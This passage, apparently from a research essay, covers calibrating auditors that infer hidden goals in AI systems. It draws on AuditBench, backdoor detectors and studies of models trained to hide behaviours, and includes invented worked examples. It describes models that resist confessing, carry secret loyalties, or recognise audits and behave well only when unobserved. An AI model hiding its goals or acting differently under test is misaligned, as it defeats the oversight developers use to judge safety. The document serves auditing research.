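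Because e covers only recorded behavior, two populations that match on e can still differ in what their members do next, for example when they believe that nobody is watching. An instrumentalist might answer that populations with the same behavior have the same goals, which would be right if e covered everything the systems would do in any situation. Since it doesn't, the argument still applies, but to predictions of what the systems do next instead of to goals.

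### How much this should worry anyone

The same argument applies equally to any extrapolation from a sample, so it is not a special objection to inferring goals. A drug trial cannot logically rule out that the drug will harm everyone who takes it after the trial ends, but doctors prescribe it anyway, with good reason. Each inference should be judged by how credible its assumptions are.

But some samples rely on assumption more than others. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2016) points out that statistical uncertainty can be calculated only for samples drawn by a probability method, such as a lottery among all members of a population. A probability method protects against every factor that could make the sample unrepresentative, including those nobody has identified. Without one, whether the sample is representative is a matter of personal belief, and people usually believe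 it is because they haven't thought of anything wrong with it. Test agents are not a probability sample, because no one can draw lots among all the ways an AI system could come to have a goal.

Drug trials often rely on volunteers, so they have the same weakness. But doctors later learn how other patients fared, which exposes bad assumptions. Nobody is likely to learn the true goals of most target systems, except for a few that reveal theirs. An AI system may also behave differently because it is being tested, whereas bacteria don't change their behavior when a doctor tests for them. The assumptions behind a goal attribution therefore deserve some trust, but less than those behind a prescription.

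Goal attributions are more credible when they rely on evidence that an agent with the goal can't easily avoid producing, such as brand recommendations from an agent that aims to promote the brand. Smith and colleagues similarly expect deception detectors that read a model's internal activity to generalize only if some consistent mechanism is at work whenever a model deceives. Such a mechanism may not exist. A chess program can repeatedly make the same kind of attacking move because its search finds it each time, without any component that represents that move.

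### Calibration across several training methods

Another way is to vary the test agents and see which evidence supports the same probability in every group. Suppose that half of the assistants in each of two groups are promoters, and that some assistants have a verbal tic. Among those trained on demonstrations, 60% of promoters and 20% of the others have it, so an assistant with the tic has a 75% chance of being a promoter. Among those trained on documents, the figures are 30% and 20%, so the chance is 60%. An attributor who says 69% for assistants with the tic in both groups is calibrated on the pooled set but not in either group. An attributor who has to give them the same probability in both groups can be calibrated in each only by ignoring the tic.

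Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, turn this idea into a theorem. They call each group a domain and divide the evidence into stable features, whose relation to the answer is the same in every domain, and spurious ones, whose relation varies. If a classifier is calibrated in enough different domains, it gives the spurious features no weight and is also calibrated in every new domain of the same type. The proof for yes/no questions needs several conditions:

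- Within each domain, the features follow bell curves around one average for "yes" cases and another for "no" cases.
- The classifier adds up the features with fixed weights before converting the total to a probability.
- The number of domains is more than twice the number of spurious features, and the domains are not related to one another in certain special ways.
- The base rate is the same in every domain, including new ones.
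- The classifier is exactly calibrated, as measured with unlimited data.

An experimenter would need at least 21 training methods to handle ten spurious features. AuditBench's four combinations of methods would be enough for one. The experimenter can give every group of test agents the same base rate, but a deployed population will have its own, so the base-rate correction is still necessary. Wald and colleagues describe the theorem as more a motivation than a full justification for using the method in practice.

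They did find that it helped with real data. On a task of recognizing tumors in tissue images, they adjusted a standard model to be better calibrated across the training hospitals, and its average accuracy at a new hospital rose from 67% to 76%. But they did not report how well calibrated the model was at the new hospital.

The condition of fixed weights is hardest to meet when the attributor is a language model. Such an attributor could recognize from an assistant's style how it was trained, then assign 75% when it sees a tic in an assistant trained on demonstrations and 60% when it sees one in an assistant trained on documents. It would be calibrated in both groups while still relying on the tic, and its success would not show what probability to assign for an assistant trained in a third way. To test for this, the experimenter has to exclude all agents from at least one training method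 from both the attributor's practice and the fitting of any correction.

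## Testing carry-over on unfamiliar kinds of agent

An experimenter can check an attributor's probabilities on test agents unlike any it has practiced on, since nobody can check them on the target system itself. If the probabilities stay calibrated when the training method, the base model or the kind of goal is new, they are more likely to stay calibrated after the next change too. If they don't, the experimenter can detect the failure by comparing them with the test agents' recorded goals.

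### Leaving one family out

Let a family be a set of test agents that share a training method, a base model or a class of goals. The test then goes as follows:

1. Build several families, each with its own clean controls and all with the same base rate.
2. Set one whole family aside.
3. Use the other families to choose the attributor's prompt, its way of stating probabilities and the type of correction, and to fit the correction.
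4. Run the finished attributor on the family set aside, and record its slope, intercept and log score there, with and without the correction.
5. Return that family to the set, take out another, and repeat until every family has had its turn.

An experimenter can easily get step 3 wrong by comparing prompts on all the agents before leaving any families out, because the experimenter will then have used every family to choose the prompt. With human attributors, each round needs different people.

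The families also have to differ enough from each other. Leaving out one of AuditBench's four combinations of training methods would keep agents very similar to the missing ones in the set, so a stricter test leaves out every model that learned from documents. Sheshadri and colleagues also released versions of their models built on Qwen 3 14B, so an experimenter could fit a correction on the demonstration-trained Llama models and test it on the document-trained Qwen models. Changing both the training method and the base model makes the test harsh, but a target system will probably differ from the test agents in several ways at once.

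Suppose an experimenter builds five families of shopping assistants, each with a different training method, and half of the assistants in each family promote the brand. The table shows invented results for an attributor whose intercept is zero in every family. In each round, the correction for one family uses the average slope of the other four.

| Family left out | Slope | How often a stated 90% is true | What the correction turns 90% into |
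|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 0.9 | 88% | 76% |
| Copying another model's answers | 0.7 | 82% | 78% |
| Demonstrations | 0.6 | 79% | 79% |
| Preference pairs | 0.5 | 75% | 80% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.3 | 66% | 82% |

The correction helps in four of the families but makes the probabilities worse for the assistants trained on documents. For assistants trained with reinforcement learning, it removes only about a third of the error. The corrected probabilities are too low in two families and too high in two others, so the experimenter should report each family separately.

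### What five families can show

If the families are interchangeable, so that the next one is as likely as any of the first five to be the hardest, the chance that a sixth family turns out worse than all five is 1 in 6. This figure is exact if the experimenter fixed the attributor before testing any of the families, and approximate if the experimenter refits a correction each round. Reducing the chance to 1 in 20 requires testing 19 families.

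Even then, the calculation doesn't say how much worse the new family could be. To estimate that, the experimenter has to assume something about how slopes vary, for example that they follow a bell curve. The five slopes in the table average 0.6, with a standard deviation s of 0.22. A 95% range for the slope of a sixth family is

0.6 ± 2.78 × s × √(1 + 1/5),

or about −0.1 to 1.3. The sixth family could therefore be well calibrated, or the attributor's probabilities could be worthless there. Twenty families with the same average and spread would still give a range of 0.1 to 1.1, because most of the uncertainty comes from real differences between families.

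These figures apply only if the families are interchangeable with the target. Researchers who implant a goal know which behavior they want, and they choose training methods that are cheap, quick and likely to work. A developer who accidentally trains a goal into a product chooses neither the goal nor a method for implanting it, so there is no reason to treat the product as a sixth draw from the same population. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly advise testing auditing tools on many kinds of model, because nobody knows which kind best represents future systems.

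An experimenter can rank the families from least to most realistic before the test, then check whether the slope falls as realism increases. If five families were interchangeable and their slopes all differed, the slopes would have a 1 in 120 chance of falling at every step. Such a result would suggest that the target, which is more realistic than any of the families, has an even lower slope.

### Audit success by training method

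AuditBench shows how much the training method can affect detection. In its best tool, a helper model supplies varied openings, and the target continues them as raw text outside the chat format. With this tool, Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator found the hidden behavior in 86.6% of audits of document-trained models that had been trained against confession with ordinary fine-tuning, and in 82.6% of audits of those trained against it with KTO. The other two groups, which were trained on demonstrations, must have averaged about 31%, since the tool's overall rate was 58.0% and all four groups were equally large.

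A likely explanation is that continuing raw text resembles what the document-trained models did in training. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* found a similar split with a very different technique, which compares a fine-tuned model's weights with the original's and keeps only the main direction of change. It improved considerably on earlier methods for AuditBench's document-trained models but helped little with those trained on demonstrations.

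The hardest models learned from demonstrations and were then trained with KTO not to confess. On these models, nine of the twelve added tools made the investigator less successful than it was with ordinary chat, and none raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. Someone who had tested the tools only on the easiest models would have expected most of them to help.

These figures measure detection, not calibration. An attributor that has learned how much weight to give its evidence on one kind of model can be miscalibrated on another if it uses the same weights there.

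To see how large the error could be, suppose an audit reports only whether a certain behavior is present. Among models that have the behavior, the audit finds it in 85% of document-trained models and 31% of demonstration-trained ones. AuditBench has no clean controls, so assume that 10% of clean models get a positive report and that half of all models have the behavior.

| | Document-trained | Demonstration-trained |
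|---|---|---|
| Correct probability after a positive report | 89% | 76% |
| Correct probability after a negative report | 14% | 43% |

An attributor calibrated on document-trained models would be somewhat overconfident about positive reports on the others. It would be far more wrong about negative reports, giving a 14% chance to a behavior that 43% of those models have. The second mistake is more serious for a developer deciding whether a system is safe to release.

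### Traces of narrow training

AuditBench's document-trained and demonstration-trained models were each fine-tuned on a large amount of material about a single behavior, which may not be true of a commercial product. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models of this kind, including 20 that had learned false facts from generated documents. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between the two models' activations over the first five tokens.

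That average difference revealed what the training had been about. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the difference translated into words such as "culinary". When the researchers added it to the model's activations, the model answered an unrelated request with a method for baking cakes. They then gave such results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out the aim of the training. GPT-5 identified the broad aim for 91% of the models when it could also send five prompts to both the trained model and the original, and for 82% with no prompts. The best agent without the activation results identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

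Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. Every training document is about the same subject, so a model can predict the documents better by always representing that subject. Consistent with this, removing the difference made three models worse at predicting their training documents and two of them better at predicting ordinary text. Adding one unrelated text for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, GPT-5 could at best identify the general subject. But one small Llama model also learned the false facts less well when its training included unrelated texts.

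Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. An attributor that practiced on narrowly trained agents could therefore learn a rule that fails on deployed systems. If half of the agents have an implanted goal, 91% of those goals leave a readable trace, and clean controls never show one, then an agent without a trace has an 8% chance of having a goal. If the goals of deployed systems leave no trace, the absence of a trace is not evidence, and the correct probability is still 50%.

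### The same behavior from different recipes

In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues give reasons to doubt that using the most realistic training method for every test agent would solve the problem. They used seven methods to train 61 small models from two base models, each to show one of three harmless behaviors, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training until models with the same behavior showed it about equally often, so that weak training could not explain why a tool had missed the behavior.

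How well an activation oracle or another tool could read a behavior from a model's internals still varied widely between training methods, and the order of the methods usually changed from one behavior to the next. Shuffling the training data made little difference in the one behavior where the researchers tried it, so chance variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the differences. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data didn't reliably hide the behavior. Across eight comparisons, it substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, raised it in two and hardly changed it in four.

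Two methods did tend to produce models that were harder to read. In one, the researchers inserted examples of the behavior into data from part of OLMo's original training, which is closer to how an accidental goal might arise. In the other, they trained a clean model of a different type on the answers of a model that already had the behavior. The oracle identified the behavior in 16.3% of cases with these second-hand models and 41.1% with models trained directly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the second-hand models are harder to read because they learn from ordinary-looking answers and never see the unnatural original data.

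These models had about a billion parameters and trivial quirks, so the percentages may not hold for larger systems. The changing order matters more for a calibration test, because the hardest training method for one goal may not be the hardest for another. The test therefore has to pair each method with several goals, as AuditBench does.

*How to train your model organism* tests whether an agent's general condition predicts how easily a tool can read its behavior. The measures of condition include how much knowledge and conversational ability a model keeps after training, and whether a judge can distinguish its reasoning from the original model's. The main experiment audited 163 models with a planted medical bias related to patients' gender, age or race. A tool that reads activations detected more of the race bias in models that kept more medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but less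 of the gender bias in models that kept more conversational ability (−0.40).

Damage from training therefore matters, but an experimenter can't assume that a less damaged agent is easier or harder to judge. The paper also advises against mixing in chat data, the remedy that Minder and colleagues proposed. In all six comparisons, doing so made a model's reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's, partly because the model picked up the formatting of the added conversations. Since the advice about realism conflicts, varying the training recipe is safer than relying on any single one.

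Some goals may leave an auditor with almost no evidence. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that fixed sets of audit prompts never exposed a model's hidden loyalty when the auditors didn't know whom it favored, and rarely did when they knew. An attributor without that knowledge could still be calibrated by reporting the base rate, but an audit that found nothing would give it no reason to report a lower probability.

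### Backdoor detectors in other rounds

Most of this evidence comes from counting correct answers, but TrojAI tested the probabilities themselves. Reese and colleagues took detectors that teams had submitted to three image classification rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, and ran each on the networks from the other two rounds. They scored the results by cross-entropy.

Several detectors did well only on the round they were made for. One team's round 2 entries carried over slightly to round 3 and poorly to round 4. Another team's round 3 entries did well on that round and poorly on the other two. By round 4, the first team had entries that did well on rounds 2 and 4 and reasonably on round 3. A third team had just as much experience by then, but its round 4 entries still did not carry over well to the earlier rounds. Experience with more kinds of network may therefore help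 a detector generalize, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Some detectors had also overfit their training networks. In round 4, one team's early entries scored very well on the training networks but poorly on the hidden ones. Its next entry did worse on the training networks but better on the hidden ones, which suggests that it relied less on peculiarities of the training set. Scores on the test set were not much better than on the holdout set, so repeated attempts had not helped the teams much.

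All these networks classified images. Reese and colleagues report that a technique that worked on images often failed on language, and that teams had to do a lot of work to adapt to each new field. They did not divide the cross-entropy between rounds into miscalibration and discrimination, so it is unclear whether the detectors still ranked the unfamiliar networks correctly and needed only a new correction, as Amram's likelihood scores did in a new model family.

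### Systems that recognize a test

A held-out family can't reveal a problem that none of the families have. One such problem is a target that can tell when somebody is auditing it. In the running example, 60% of brand promoters and 20% of other assistants mention the brand unprompted. Suppose deployed promoters recognize four audits out of five and then behave like everyone else. During audits, they mention the brand in

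0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%

of cases. If half of the assistants are promoters, one that mentions the brand has a 58% chance of being a promoter, and one that doesn't has a 47% chance. An attributor calibrated on the test agents would say 75% and 33%. As recognition becomes perfect, both correct figures approach the base rate of 50%, so the audit provides no evidence at all.

An experimenter can build a family of agents that pursue their goal only when nothing suggests an audit, and leave these agents out of the practice set. If the attributor remains calibrated on them, it has at least learned not to infer too much from good behavior. AuditBench's training against confession is a mild version of this, because it teaches a model to respond differently to questions an auditor might ask. But the experimenter chooses which clues the agents learn to recognize, such as blunt questions about goals,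 and a real system may rely on others.

Making the audit harder to recognize is therefore also worthwhile. The attributor can work from records of ordinary use, which contain no special questions. If it has to ask questions, the experimenter can mix its conversations with those of real customers and have another capable model try to tell the two apart. If that model does no better than chance, the target may not be able to recognize the audit either. This check does not depend on the target's honesty, but a target with more information about its own customers might detect something the other model missed.

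### Flaws that nobody planned

Implanted goals also differ from the target's goal in that somebody chose them. A few unplanned flaws with known causes could help fill this gap. One example is the AuditBench models that made up the user's replies. This was a habit rather than a goal, but it sets a good standard for an answer key because correcting the training data almost eliminated the behavior. That is stronger evidence of the cause than a plausible explanation alone.

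To use such a case, the experimenter collects only the evidence that was available before anyone knew the explanation. The attributor then assigns probabilities to several possible goals and to the possibility that there was no unusual goal. Anyone who has heard of the case is excluded as an attributor, as is any language model whose training data may include an account of it, so the best cases are recent or unpublished.

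The known cases can make an attributor look better at recognizing goals than it is, because people find obvious flaws more often than subtle ones. Suppose 100 systems each have an unplanned goal, obvious in 40 and subtle in 60, and investigators find 36 of the obvious goals and 6 of the subtle ones. If an attributor assigns the true goal a probability of 90% when it is obvious and 30% when it is subtle, the average probability is 81% across the 42 known cases but only 54% across all 100.

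Checking calibration also requires cases where suspicion turned out to be unfounded, which investigators have less reason to publish. A developer could record every investigation it opens, including the attributor's probabilities at the start and the eventual finding. Until such records exist, a few natural cases can show that an attributor is badly overconfident, but they can't confirm that it is calibrated.

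### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

People who consult human experts have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A government that wants to know how far sea levels will rise can't wait for the answer, but it can test how well its experts judge their own uncertainty. In 1991, Roger Cooke set out a method for this, often called the Classical Model. As *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* describes it, the experts answer the questions of interest along with closely related calibration questions whose answers the researchers know or will learn during the study.

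For each quantity, an expert typically gives three values, which the true value should fall below with probabilities of 5%, 50% and 95%. These divide the possible answers into four ranges with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If a share s_i of the N true answers falls into range i, which has probability p_i, the method calculates

2N Σ s_i ln(s_i/p_i)

and finds how often a calibrated expert would get a result at least that large. That p-value is the expert's accuracy score. A second score rewards narrow ranges, and the product of the two determines the expert's weight when the researchers combine everyone's answers. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, a study of foodborne disease, notes that the second score changes only slowly with the width of the ranges, so accuracy usually has more influence on the weights.

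Suppose ten true answers fall into one expert's four ranges 0, 5, 5 and 0 times, and into another's 3, 2, 2 and 3 times. By the usual approximation, their accuracy scores are 0.55 and 0.002. The second expert's ranges are far too narrow, so that expert will have almost no influence unless the others score as badly.

Experts are often poorly calibrated. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, review 33 applications of the method from 2006 to March 2015, in which fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Overall, the weighted combinations were more accurate and more informative than simple averages. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reports that weighting did better than averaging in all but one of the 33 studies, but this comparison tested the weights on the same questions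 used to set them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes the same objection to an earlier comparison across 45 studies, and adds that the earlier comparison measured success by the same product that determines the weights.

A fairer test is to set the weights using some of the calibration questions and score the combination on the rest. Eggstaff and colleagues did this for every possible split in 62 studies. *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments of twenty-first century sea-level rise”*, whose authors had used the method themselves, cites the results in support of it. But splitting the questions this way is more like leaving out individual agents than leaving out a family. Both sets of questions come from the same study and all were answerable, so the results don't show whether good judgment on them carries over to a question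 about the distant future.

According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), Bolger and Rowe argue that ten questions are too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two calibrations would take 1,546 judgments. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) mentions two older criticisms, that the weights depend heavily on which questions the researchers choose and that the accuracy score is not a proper scoring rule. Because the rule is not proper, the first expert in the example could raise the accuracy score from 0.55 to 0.68 by deliberately giving an absurd range for one of the ten questions, so that 1, 4, 5 and 0 answers fall in the four intervals.

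According to the 2026 paper, the calibration questions may also not be independent. If ten questions concern prices in one industry and an unexpected recession lowers all those prices, every expert's errors will be in the same direction. Test agents that resemble one another cause the same problem.

An experimenter with several attributors can borrow the idea of weighting them by past performance and avoid some of these faults by basing the weights on the log score, which is proper, and on many families of agents instead of many similar agents. The experimenter should then compare the weighted combination with a plain average on a family that wasn't used to set the weights. If the average does as well, there is no reason to rely on the weights for the target.

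### What to report

For the shopping assistants, a useful calibration report could contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Attributor | A named language model with a fixed prompt, judging twenty recorded conversations |
| Question | Does the assistant promote the brand? |
| Population | 500 kitchenware and electronics assistants on two base models, half of them clean controls |
| Training methods | The five in the earlier table, with 100 assistants each |
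| Uptake | How often each family favors the brand, and how many assistants failed the checks |
| Base rate | 50% in every family, disclosed to the attributor |
| Held-out results | Slopes from 0.3 to 0.9, with an interval for each family |
| Link to the target | The target reveals its goal about as readily as assistants in at least one of the families |

Szablewski and colleagues recommend, as a minimum standard, reporting how strongly each model shows its behavior. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether an attributor did badly on one family because the training method hid the goal or because the goal was weak. Experimenters should also report which families they left out, what could be adjusted in each round, and whether anyone changed the attributor after seeing the results.

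The last row is the most likely to be wrong, so it should be specific enough to dispute. A critic could challenge the version in the table by arguing that the target's developer trained it on far more varied data, or that the target recognizes audits. A vaguer claim, such as "The results generalize to deployed systems", would give a critic nothing to investigate.

The probability for the target should also reflect the differences between families. If the attributor assigns 90%, the held-out results imply a likelihood ratio between about 1.9 and 7.2. If the shop thinks that one in ten deployed assistants promotes the brand, the probability that this one does is between 18% and 45%, provided it resembles one of the five families.
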